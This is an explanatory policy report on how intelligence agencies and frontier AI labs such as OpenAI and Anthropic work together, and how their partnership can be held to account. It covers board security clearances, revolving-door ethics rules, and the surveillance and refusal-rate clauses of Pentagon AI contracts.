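# Accountability when intelligence agencies become partners of frontier AI labs

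## The agencies, the labs and what accountability means

Intelligence agencies gather secret information for governments, mostly about foreign states and groups, and some also protect government computers. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. In the United States, the two have worked more closely since 2024. Agencies buy the labs' models, help protect them from theft and test some of them before release, while former intelligence officials have taken board seats and jobs at the labs.

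The agencies and the labs each had their own overseers before they became partners. A few members of Congress, a court that meets in secret and some internal investigators oversee the agencies, and most of what they learn stays classified. A lab faces scrutiny from its board, investors, regulators and reporters, much of it in public. Conduct that involves both an agency and a lab is harder to oversee. A congressional committee can question the agency about its part but has no routine view into the lab's research. The lab's board can question the chief executive about the lab's part, but directors without security clearances cannot read the agency's files.

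A dispute in December 2026 shows how this can look from outside. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office in the Commerce Department that tests AI models. According to VandeHei, the Trump administration then asked the labs to pause the work, and the matter stayed secret for months. Two days after that report, the NSA denied that it was slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency did not say whether it had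 asked for a pause. A pause may well have been wise, as VandeHei thinks, but a reader of all three reports still cannot tell who asked whom for what, or which labs complied.

### Accountability as a relation

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which is whoever the actor answers to. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This meaning is narrower than openness or good behaviour in general, which people often call accountability. An outsider can check for it in any arrangement by asking who must answer, to whom, with what information and with what consequence.

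For Bovens, being held to account differs from volunteering information because consequences are possible, even if no one ever imposes them. A consequence can be a fine, a veto, a forced resignation or bad publicity. The forum need not impose it alone. Audit offices usually expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. American inspectors general work in much the same way, investigating an agency from inside and reporting to both its head and Congress.

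Transparency is not enough under this definition. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships*, published in July 2026, set out principles for its security work, along with a summary of the limits in its Pentagon agreement. A committee or a journalist can ask about these, but publication by itself doesn't oblige the company to answer. Consultation is not enough either, because it gathers opinions before a decision, while accountability in Bovens's sense requires an actor to account for its conduct afterwards, so a working group between an agency and a lab could meet every week without holding either to account.

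Labs can also be accountable to agencies. An agency that examines an unreleased model learns facts about it, judges it and may be able to impose a consequence, such as a delayed release or the loss of a contract. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If that is right, the labs have become more accountable to the state, but the public has learned little about the standard they must meet. Whether anyone can hold the agency to account for how it uses that power is a separate and harder question.

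### The agencies and their secrets

The NSA, part of the Defense Department, has the closest technical ties to the labs. It spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Its director also leads the Central Security Service, which links the NSA to the military's own codebreakers, and US Cyber Command, the military's force for attack and defence in computer networks. Before his confirmation, Gen. Joshua Rudd answered questions from the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) about holding all three posts. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the director also decides which AI models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models".

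The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad, writes analysis for the president and carries out covert action, meaning operations in which the government intends to hide its role. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office buys AI for the armed forces and spreads its use. It handled the large contracts with frontier labs in 2025, but it is not an intelligence agency.

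The Director of National Intelligence heads the intelligence community and advises the president. Jay Clayton has held the post since 3 August 2026, according to ODNI's *Leadership*. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in October Clayton also took over the White House's AI portfolio, which covers domestic technology and economic policy. Clayton therefore supervises the agencies' dealings with the labs and also helps set policy for the industry.

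Officials classify information as confidential, secret or top secret, according to the damage they expect from its disclosure. A clearance makes a person eligible to see material up to a given level. Before that person can see a particular document, someone must also decide that their work requires it, a condition known as need-to-know. Cleared people must therefore keep some information from one another as well as from the public.

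In surveillance law, a *US person* is a citizen, a permanent resident or one of certain American organisations. US persons have stronger protection than foreigners abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) put national security wiretapping inside the United States under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The government must generally show the court probable cause to believe that a target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

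Under *Section 702*, which Congress added in 2008, the court approves general procedures for up to a year, and the agencies can then compel American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual order for each target. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies also collect the messages Americans send to a target. A *query* is a later search of what the agencies already hold, for instance by an American's name or email address. The main dispute in Congress is whether a query should require a warrant. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but existing court orders let collection continue until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

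*Executive Order 12333*, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs collection outside FISA, mostly abroad and without court approval. A president can rewrite an executive order without asking Congress. The boundary between what FISA covers and what executive orders cover can shift. Days before Section 702 of FISA lapsed, two Republican committee chairs urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. A presidential memo of June 2026 forbids the use of AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The protection this offers depends on what these laws and orders allow.

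### The double black box

The best-known name for the overseers' difficulty is the "double black box", from *The Double Black Box* (2025) by Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia. Deeks knew the classified side from serving as deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council in 2021 and 2022, according to the profile in the Miller Center's piece of the same title. The first box is the secrecy around national security decisions. The second is the AI model, whose users and even programmers generally cannot trace how it reached a recommendation. In an essay also titled *The Double Black Box*, published by Just Security before the book, Deeks argued that using such models in secret decision-making makes the executive harder to check from outside and leaves officials unable to understand fully how they reach their own decisions.

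Suppose an intelligence analyst uses a model that picks out one phone number among millions as a likely terrorist's. Because the work is classified, the public does not learn of it. The analyst may be unable to explain which data led to the result, so a government lawyer cannot easily judge whether acting on it is lawful. If the result is wrong, the fault might lie with the analyst, the agency that bought the model or the company that trained it.

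*Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) summarises a lecture in which Deeks predicted that the usual overseers would struggle. Members of Congress depend on the executive for information and may not know which incidents to investigate. Courts must wait for a case and then tend to defer. Lawyers inside the agencies will find it hard to trace what data went into a model, especially when a contractor trained it.

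The second box, the model's technical opacity, seems less of a barrier than the first. Someone who can run a model on known cases can measure how often it errs without understanding how it works, much as a laboratory can test a drug before anyone knows its mechanism. But this requires access to the model and to realistic data, and secrecy can block both. Much of the opacity that looks technical to an outside overseer may therefore come from classification or trade secrets, and an order to disclose could reduce it.

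Deeks proposes that Congress pass a statute for high-risk uses, modelled on the law for covert action, with presidential sign-off and reports to Congress. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, objects that covert-action reporting assumes separate events that an agency can list, while an AI system may run continuously in the background, and somebody would have to decide which of its outputs to report to Congress. Patel also doubts Deeks's suggestion that technology companies can act as a check, because they have pushed hard for security agencies to adopt AI. In early 2026, however, Anthropic refused to drop certain limits on military use, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. A lab can therefore resist, but other labs will have noticed the consequences, and a company's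 refusal does not replace a forum to which the agency must answer.

### The case for partnership

Agencies still have reason to work with the labs. A government that does not understand the most capable models cannot defend against them or regulate them sensibly. In June 2026, Defense One (2026) quoted Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, as saying Rudd had told him that Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. The account is second-hand and leaves out the conditions of the test. Even a much weaker result would give the NSA good reason to want such a model before an adversary has one like it.

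The other practical argument is staffing. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and the people to test top models by attacking them and to handle a sudden encryption crisis. That reflects American choices more than necessity. Britain has a civilian AI Security Institute, and Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA's British counterparts said they got access to Mythos through it. In Washington, the civilian side may have become less visible. In June 2026, a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) raised reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

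Another argument, from democracy, is that elected governments should decide how the state uses its tools. An essay in the legal journal Lawfare compares an AI lab to the maker of a fighter jet, which does not get to tell the Pentagon what missions to fly. OpenAI takes a similar position on the hardest questions. The principle is sound, but it supports decisions that voters and their representatives can examine, and a private agreement between officials and a supplier does not allow that scrutiny. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) judges the current US practice of regulating military AI through contracts to be flexible but deeply inadequate.

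The partnership grew quickly. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies. The Pentagon signed its contracts with frontier labs in July 2025, and its designation of Anthropic followed on 27 February 2026. By April the NSA was nonetheless using Mythos, and in May The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a classified contract between Anthropic and the government was nearly complete. The executive order on testing and the presidential memo came in June, and the memo called for "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies. In August the White House and the companies were working on secret safety measures while lawmakers complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" (Defense One, 2026,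 *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Clayton took on the AI portfolio in October, and the dispute over encryption research became public in December.

### Four questions for any safeguard

The United States has been trying out safeguards on its intelligence agencies since the 1970s, so there is a record of how well those safeguards work. We can compare the cases by asking the same four questions of each. Did the safeguard detect the abuse, or did a leaker or reporter find it first? Did the safeguard stop the abuse? How long after the abuse began did it stop? Did the correction last after attention moved on?

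The answers will miss abuse that nobody has found. They will also understate the value of safeguards that deter officials from misconduct, because successful deterrence leaves no scandal to count.

FBI queries about US persons in Section 702 data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, according to the official figures in *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The count does not show whether any given search was proper. Most of the fall has held so far, but Congress did not write the FBI's approval rules for these searches into law until 2024, and the section containing them lapsed in 2026.

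## Former officials, security clearances and who inside a lab may know

A lab's directors can question a secret project long before Congress or a court hears of it. How well they do so depends on their backgrounds and on what the government lets each of them read. Former intelligence officials know how secret programmes go wrong, and they can often regain a clearance faster than another director could get a first one. But they may still see an agency's requests from the agency's point of view.

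### Directors, trustees and staff

Gen. Paul Nakasone led the NSA and US Cyber Command until February 2024. On 13 June that year, OpenAI (2024) announced that he had joined its board and would sit on its Safety and Security Committee, citing his cybersecurity experience. In a later profile of the directors, Inside Philanthropy still lists him on both and reports that the committee can require fixes or delays before a model is released. A former head of the NSA therefore has a say in whether OpenAI's models are ready for release. The agency's current head decides which models count as covered frontier models.

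In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed a serving government adviser, Paul Christiano, to the same committee. Until 2021 Christiano led research at OpenAI on making AI systems follow human intentions. He is also a senior technical adviser at CAISI, where he is to recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal keeps an OpenAI director from evaluating OpenAI's competitors, but it also deprives CAISI of an experienced tester. It can't remove what Christiano already knows about rival labs' models, so CAISI has to rely on the law against disclosing trade secrets to protect that information.

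The five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can select and remove a share of its directors that grows over time to a majority, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. In June 2025 the Trust appointed Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Fontaine had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon, according to Anthropic. In January 2026 the Trust added Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court (Anthropic, 2026). Trustees influence classified work indirectly, by choosing directors who oversee it.

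Advisers have less formal power. In August 2025 Anthropic set up a national security advisory council whose members included David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester. The council has no vote, and Anthropic does not have to publish the advice it receives.

Former officials also hold staff jobs, where they may have more day-to-day influence. In 2025 OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, had come from the Pentagon, and Anthropic's, Tarun Chhabra, from the National Security Council. OpenAI's head of policy operations, Morgan Dwyer, had worked at the White House and the Commerce and Defense departments, according to SERC's *Morgan Dwyer Biography* (2025). In 2026 OpenAI hired Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, to lead a small team whose subjects include relations between labs and governments, according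 to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball*.

The most senior recent hire is Dan Driscoll, whom OpenAI made its senior counselor for national security modernization on 2 November 2026. He had stepped down as Army secretary two months earlier. He is to advise allied governments and, in OpenAI's words, "help internal OpenAI teams understand the operational needs" of national security institutions. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, said OpenAI hires such officials to strengthen its relations and business with government (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*).

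### Executives in uniform and the talent reserve

People also move from the companies into government, sometimes without leaving their jobs. On 13 June 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives as part-time officers of Detachment 201, a reserve unit for senior advisers (U.S. Army, *Army Launches Detachment 201*, 2025). They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief. Three more joined on 10 June 2026. The Army did not list any of the three as working for a frontier lab, and by then it described Weil as a former OpenAI executive (U.S. Army, *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps*, 2026). The unit therefore links the Army to the wider technology industry more than it links intelligence agencies to frontier labs.

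It has still become a test of the conflict-of-interest rules. Two weeks after the first ceremony, *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that the four would not step back from their companies' dealings with the Pentagon. OpenAI had announced a $200 million defence contract within days of the ceremony. An Army spokesperson replied that the executives made no purchasing decisions. A year later, another spokesperson said recusal was mandatory in any matter affecting members' financial interests, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*. The Democracy Defenders Fund, a watchdog group, has asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate.

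Both Army statements can be true, because an officer can stay out of a contract award and still advise generals on the kind of system the officer's company sells. The Army credits the first group with influencing its strategies for autonomous systems and counter-drone technology. If that is right, there is better evidence that the executives influenced the Army than that the Army influenced their companies.

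The government now wants a larger pool of such people. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Office of Personnel Management 120 days to begin setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government. On 1 December the office accidentally published a draft recruitment page and soon took it down, according to Wolfram's *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Washington Sun. Volunteers would need US citizenship and a clearance. They would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies, probably as temporary "special government employees".

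Officials said volunteers would never advise on matters tied to their own employers, although the office was still working out the conflict-of-interest rules. Such a rule could backfire in the emergencies it is meant for. If one lab's model failed, the people who knew it best could not advise the government, and some of those who did might work for the lab's competitors.

The June memorandum also suggests that agencies help willing companies with "personnel vetting". This could protect a lab from spies, but it could also give an agency some influence over who works on unclassified research, depending on whether the agency only passes on warnings or recommends whom to hire.

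### How a company gets cleared

A company can get a security clearance only if a government agency, or a contractor that already has clearance, sponsors it for work that requires access to classified information. For most companies, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines the business, including any foreign ownership or control. If satisfied, it declares the company eligible for classified work up to a certain level. These rules have been federal regulation (32 CFR Part 117) since February 2021.

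According to eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, some managers must hold clearances at the same level as the company's: the senior management official, who is responsible for the whole operation; the facility security officer, who supervises the protection of secrets; and an official in charge of detecting insider threats. The same employee can fill the last two posts.

The company then has to list everyone else with power over it, meaning majority owners and anyone with direct or indirect authority over its management or its classified contracts. This can include the whole board. For each person, the security agency either requires a clearance or lets the company exclude that person from classified information. To exclude someone formally, the board passes a resolution and sends the agency a copy.

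The resolution affirms that the director "will not require, will not have" access to the classified information given to the company. An excluded director cannot read classified contract annexes, test results or accounts of what went wrong after deployment. A board can also exclude a director only from higher levels of classification, for instance from top secret but not secret material. Even fully cleared directors see only the classified information that officials decide they need to know.

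The resolution must also affirm that the director's position would not let them "adversely affect" how the company performs classified contracts. This is an odd requirement, because a director's job is to decide what the company does. The government may read the phrase narrowly, as a promise not to endanger secrets or disrupt delivery. But the wording also allows a broader reading, in which an excluded director who pressed for strict limits on an agency's use of a model would no longer qualify for exclusion.

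The senior management official, by contrast, must stay fully informed of classified operations and cannot delegate responsibility for them to a subordinate. Each year this official must certify in writing that the company has inspected its own security. The security agency also carries out its own reviews, and a company that refuses them loses its eligibility. The law firm Blank Rome warns in *NISPOM Creates New Requirements for Senior Management Officials* that the agency intends to hold these officials to account.

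This is accountability in Bovens's sense, but it covers only how well the lab keeps secrets. The lab could pass every inspection while an agency used its model in ways most of the lab's directors would have refused to support.

### Nine directors and a classified deployment

A hypothetical lab has nine directors. The chair, who is a retired general, and the chief executive hold top secret clearances, and the board has formally excluded the other seven from access to classified information. An intelligence agency wants to run the lab's model on a classified network, and the chief executive asks the board to approve the deal.

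All nine directors receive an unclassified paper that gives the price of $90 million over two years and the agency's promise to respect the lab's usage policy. Only the chair and the chief executive may read the classified annex. It explains that the model will rank intercepted messages so that analysts read the most suspicious first, and that in a trial the model wrongly flagged 4% of harmless messages. The chair and the chief executive cannot tell the other directors what the model will do. If the chair votes against the deal because of the error rate, the chair cannot tell them why.

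One of the two informed directors, the chief executive, is also asking for approval. The other, the chair, is therefore the only informed director who can judge the proposal independently, and the chair spent a career working with agencies like the customer. If the agency decided that the chair did not need to know, no director could make an informed and independent judgment.

The seven other directors keep more power than this may suggest, because the rules restrict what they can read but not their votes. The full board can refuse all classified work, cap the money, make the contract expire after six months unless the board renews it, or replace the chief executive. It can also set red lines in unclassified language, such as a ban on ranking the messages of US persons, and require the chair to confirm in writing that the annex complies with them. If that isn't enough, the board can ask the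 agency for an unclassified summary or for clearances for two more directors, and wait for a response before deciding.

The board also has an easier option, because Delaware company law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, lets it delegate decisions to a committee and rely in good faith on what officers report. A committee of the two cleared directors could approve the deal that afternoon, and the other seven would learn nothing from the decision. With written conditions, all nine could at least check later whether the conditions were met, even if the chair answered only yes or no.

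On a real board, outsiders may not know which directors are in the chair's position. Officials lose access to classified information when they leave government, and regain it only if an agency or a cleared company sponsors them. Outsiders therefore cannot infer from Nakasone's career what he can read at OpenAI today. Similarly, Anthropic's trustees have to judge directors whose classified work they may be unable to see. The trustees' power over the board could count as "indirect authority" under the rules, and the government could then require the company to clear or exclude them too.

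### Rules for people who change sides

The main US law on former officials is a criminal statute that restricts their contacts with government on behalf of a new employer. It permanently bars them from trying to influence the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, if they worked on it personally and substantially. The bar lasts two years for matters that were under their responsibility in their last year of service. Senior officials must also wait a year before seeking official action from their former department on anyone else's behalf. The statute does not stop former officials from taking the job, but a separate procurement law bars those who held certain roles on a contract worth more than $10 million from taking pay from that contractor for a year.

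These rules do not cover much of Driscoll's record. Rogelberg reports that, as Army secretary, Driscoll pushed the military to buy commercial software instead of custom-built systems. He also swore in the second group of Detachment 201. Both steps could help technology companies in general, including OpenAI, but the permanent bar covers certain specific matters, not broad policy. The statute also does not prevent him from explaining to OpenAI's staff how the Army thinks. Nothing in the reporting suggests that Driscoll broke a rule.

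In 2017 Congress tightened the rules for generals, admirals and civilians of similar rank, who may not lobby the Defense Department for one or two years after leaving. The ban covers some behind-the-scenes work as well as meetings. Nakasone's ban has expired. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found that the Pentagon did not ask contractors to confirm that the former officials they employed were obeying the ban. Many senior defence officials must also get a written ethics opinion before a contractor can pay them, but the Pentagon does not routinely publish these opinions, so outsiders can seldom check them.

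A different criminal law bars people who serve in government while keeping a company job from taking part in matters that would affect their employer's finances. It covers Detachment 201 and would cover the talent reserve. Advice on broad strategy usually falls outside this law too, although a company may gain more from a change in what the Army wants to buy than from any single contract.

### Capture or skill

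Critics of these appointments fear capture, in which people who are supposed to check an agency come to share its aims. Responsible Statecraft's *Former NSA chief revolves through OpenAI's door* argued that OpenAI should not use worries about AI safety to push Nakasone's appointment through. Defenders reply that labs need former officials' expertise, because foreign spies want to steal labs' models and few people know more about such theft than a former NSA director. Former officials also know how agencies read the law. An engineer may think a contract that permits "any lawful use" sets a meaningful limit, whereas a former agency lawyer would know how much surveillance is lawful.

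Researchers have found both effects in other industries. The economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in 2012 that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, so clients had been paying largely for the connection. In 2017 Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster found that financial firms took less risk after hiring former regulators, which fits the idea that firms hire them for what they know. Neither result applies directly to a lab's board, but together they suggest looking at what a former official does there.

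The GAO's 2021 report found that 14 of the largest defence contractors employed 1,718 former senior and acquisition officials of the Defense Department in 2019. The figure shows that moving from the department to a contractor is common, but it does not separate an engineer who never calls the Pentagon from an executive hired for the contacts. It also cannot include a serving official who is lenient with a company in the hope of a job, and it predates the frontier labs' defence contracts.

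The evidence from the labs is thin, and some of it counts against simple capture. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, five months before Nakasone joined, so his vote cannot explain that change. The new direction may have led to his appointment. Anthropic had Fontaine on its Trust and a council full of former officials when it refused the Pentagon's terms in early 2026. Having former officials evidently doesn't guarantee that a lab will do what the government wants, although nobody outside the company knows whether they argued for or against the refusal.

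Driscoll's job description is better evidence of influence on a lab, because it says OpenAI expects him to bring the needs of security institutions to its teams. But it shows only what OpenAI intends, and he has been there for only a month. An outsider would need to know which decisions former officials took part in, what they advised and when they recused themselves to find an effect. Neither lab publishes its board minutes. Both could publish a list of recusals, describing the subject of each in unclassified terms, without revealing secrets.

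## Contracts and the limits written into them

A board that wants to limit what an agency does with its model has to get the limit into a contract. Outsiders have seen only parts of the labs' Pentagon contracts. OpenAI has published several clauses of its agreement. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 other pages, many heavily redacted, that were released through a records lawsuit.

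### The 2025 prototype agreements

CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, announced the awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July 2025, worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's award dates from a month earlier. Spending seems to have started far below that limit. HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts, lists OpenAI's award as worth up to $1,999,999 and gives almost the same figure for Anthropic's.

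Both are "other transaction" agreements, which Congress created so that agencies could buy research and prototypes from companies that avoid ordinary government contracts. Ordinary contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook with standard clauses on changes, disputes and termination. Other transaction agreements fall outside it, so the parties have only the protections they negotiate. Tillipman points out that the law on contract disputes, which gives ordinary contractors a route to a ruling and usually to money, does not apply either, unless the parties copy its procedures into their agreement.

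The public also loses information, because such agreements are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's spending database, according to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command*. But the same freedom lets a lab with enough bargaining power negotiate limits that no standard clause contains.

Under the agreements, all four companies would supply their best language models and advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy. In return, the Pentagon could give them test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The labs would brief officials on how their models performed and where the technology was heading. Their engineers and policy staff would join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google would also report on how adversaries use AI.

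The labs also had to give the Pentagon forecasts of the risks in their own upcoming models. This makes some sense, because people outside a lab know little about a model still in training. But Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on their own products' risks. A lab has reason to understate a fault that could lose it a sale and to exaggerate a danger that only its next model can counter.

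On 27 February 2026 OpenAI signed an amendment that extended its work to classified networks and placed its engineers with the military. They help government staff set up and use the system, and they can work in the combatant commands, which run US military operations. Anthropic may have a similar arrangement. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relays a report that about six Anthropic engineers work inside the NSA. Engineers on site can see how an agency really uses a model, but their job is to make the agency's projects succeed, and they can stay only as long as the agency wants them.

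The OpenAI amendment has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section. That is weak evidence that those companies lack oversight terms, since the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

### OpenAI's clauses, word by word

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The phrase lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the company. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department, the company's agreement likewise starts by letting the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", then sets limits.

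Under the contract, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. If the department changed its policy to require less human control, the ban would become narrower. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The only document the published text identifies by date is a directive on autonomous weapons from 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing. The text names the surveillance laws without specifying a version, although Congress has amended FISA many times.

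The February text prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' "private information". Almost every surveillance programme has some constraint, so the first phrase excluded very little. The second left a large gap because, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explained, the Pentagon could still have used location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers.

After a public backlash, the two sides agreed on two more sentences, which OpenAI published on 2 March. One bans "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. In the other, the department "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with commercially acquired personal data. The two sides had not yet formally signed the new language when Axios reported it.

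The additions close the gap for bought data, but some of their wording is weaker than it looks. The first sentence opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which Tillipman reads as tying the ban to laws that the Pentagon interprets. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" matter even more, because intelligence agencies distinguish between collecting data on their targets and picking up other people's data along the way. They call the second kind incidental, even when they know it will happen on a large scale.

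The contract's published parts also do not define "surveillance". In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, says the Pentagon might not apply the word to a model that compiles dossiers on citizens from federal and commercial databases. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. His view seems too pessimistic, because the contract's sentence on surveillance also bans "tracking" and "monitoring" and mentions commercial data by name. It is less clear whether the ban covers a dossier that an agency compiles on someone while investigating somebody else.

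OpenAI also announced that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Neither of the added sentences contains this promise, and Carson doubted that the contract did. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, wrote the same week that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

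No agreement between OpenAI and the NSA has been made public, so the exclusion appears to still stand. But the NSA's deputy director has since asked for all the models, and OpenAI's newer principles do not rule out intelligence work. The exclusion also did not cover the CIA, which is outside the Defense Department, or US Cyber Command, which has the same chief as the NSA. HigherGov lists Cyber Command as having signed a $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI in October 2025.

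### Location data that an agency has bought

Suppose a Defense Department agency buys a year of location records from a data broker, drawn from apps on 200,000 phones in an American city. An analyst asks a model which phones were at a protest outside a military base and where each one spent the following night. The answer includes the home addresses of most of the protesters. Something similar has happened without a frontier model. In 2021, an inquiry by Senator Ron Wyden's office found that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought access to Americans' location data and searched it without a warrant. The Pentagon replied that the agency's lawyers had approved.

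If the lawyers approve again, the search can go ahead under "any lawful use", and the lab has no clause to cite against it. OpenAI's February wording would probably allow it too, since the agency could argue that data sold openly is not private. The March wording should forbid it, because the analyst is deliberately tracking Americans with bought data.

Now suppose the analyst starts from a foreign diplomat's phone and asks which other phones spent time near it. Many of them belong to Americans, and the model again works out where their owners live. The agency can say it was tracking the diplomat and came across the Americans incidentally. Whether the March clause forbids this search depends on what the analyst meant to do.

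A categorical ban would prohibit the model from processing bought location data about US persons. It would rule out both searches, and a reviewer could check compliance from the data, without asking about anyone's intentions. But the records identify phones and not their owners' citizenship, so the agency would have to guess which phones belong to Americans or keep the model away from data on every phone in the country. The ban would also block a search for a kidnapped American. Exceptions could allow such searches, but someone would have to decide when an exception applies.

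The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out partly over commercial data on Americans. According to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, Anthropic offered to let the NSA use its technology on classified material collected under FISA. In return it wanted a binding guarantee that the technology would not be used on such commercial data, and the Pentagon refused. A court supervises the interception of messages under FISA, but agencies can buy data from brokers without a judge's approval, so Anthropic was asking for a contractual limit where the legal limits were weakest.

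"Lawful" is also hard for a lab to interpret. During the March controversy, Mulligan wrote that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to acquire or analyse commercially available data at scale, but a declassified 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had described defence agencies collecting such data. If a senior official at the company that negotiated the deal could get this wrong, the public can hardly know what it has been promised.

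### "Minimal refusal rates"

Hegseth's January memo told the department to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military applications. Labs also train their models to decline some requests, and one of the released documents, an expanded OpenAI contract numbered P00003, applies the same idea to these refusals. It describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government signed a separate document agreeing to P00003 on 6 February, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

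OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson said the Pentagon proposed it in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the signed contract did not include it. The Intercept says it asked only for final contracts and that none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. The lawyer eventually said that it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

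A Pentagon spokesperson added that the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI, so it could have been in an earlier contract that the parties replaced. The 27 February amendment has the same heading, but the government blacked out the text beneath it.

Both accounts agree that the Pentagon asked for the wording, and the final P00003 would show whether OpenAI accepted it. Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably means few or no safeguards. It could mean something milder, since an analyst can't do much with a model that refuses to summarise a report about a bombing. Even so, OpenAI defended its deal by saying it would not give the military a model with "guardrails off", and the model's refusal rate is one measure of whether OpenAI kept that promise.

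### The NSA's agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic seems to have obtained better terms from the NSA than from the department the NSA belongs to. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing the New York Times, reports that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles personally approved the arrangement. The contract, which was still being finalised, barred the model from processing Americans' data and left out the phrase "any lawful use". The White House reportedly wanted to use it as a template for other companies.

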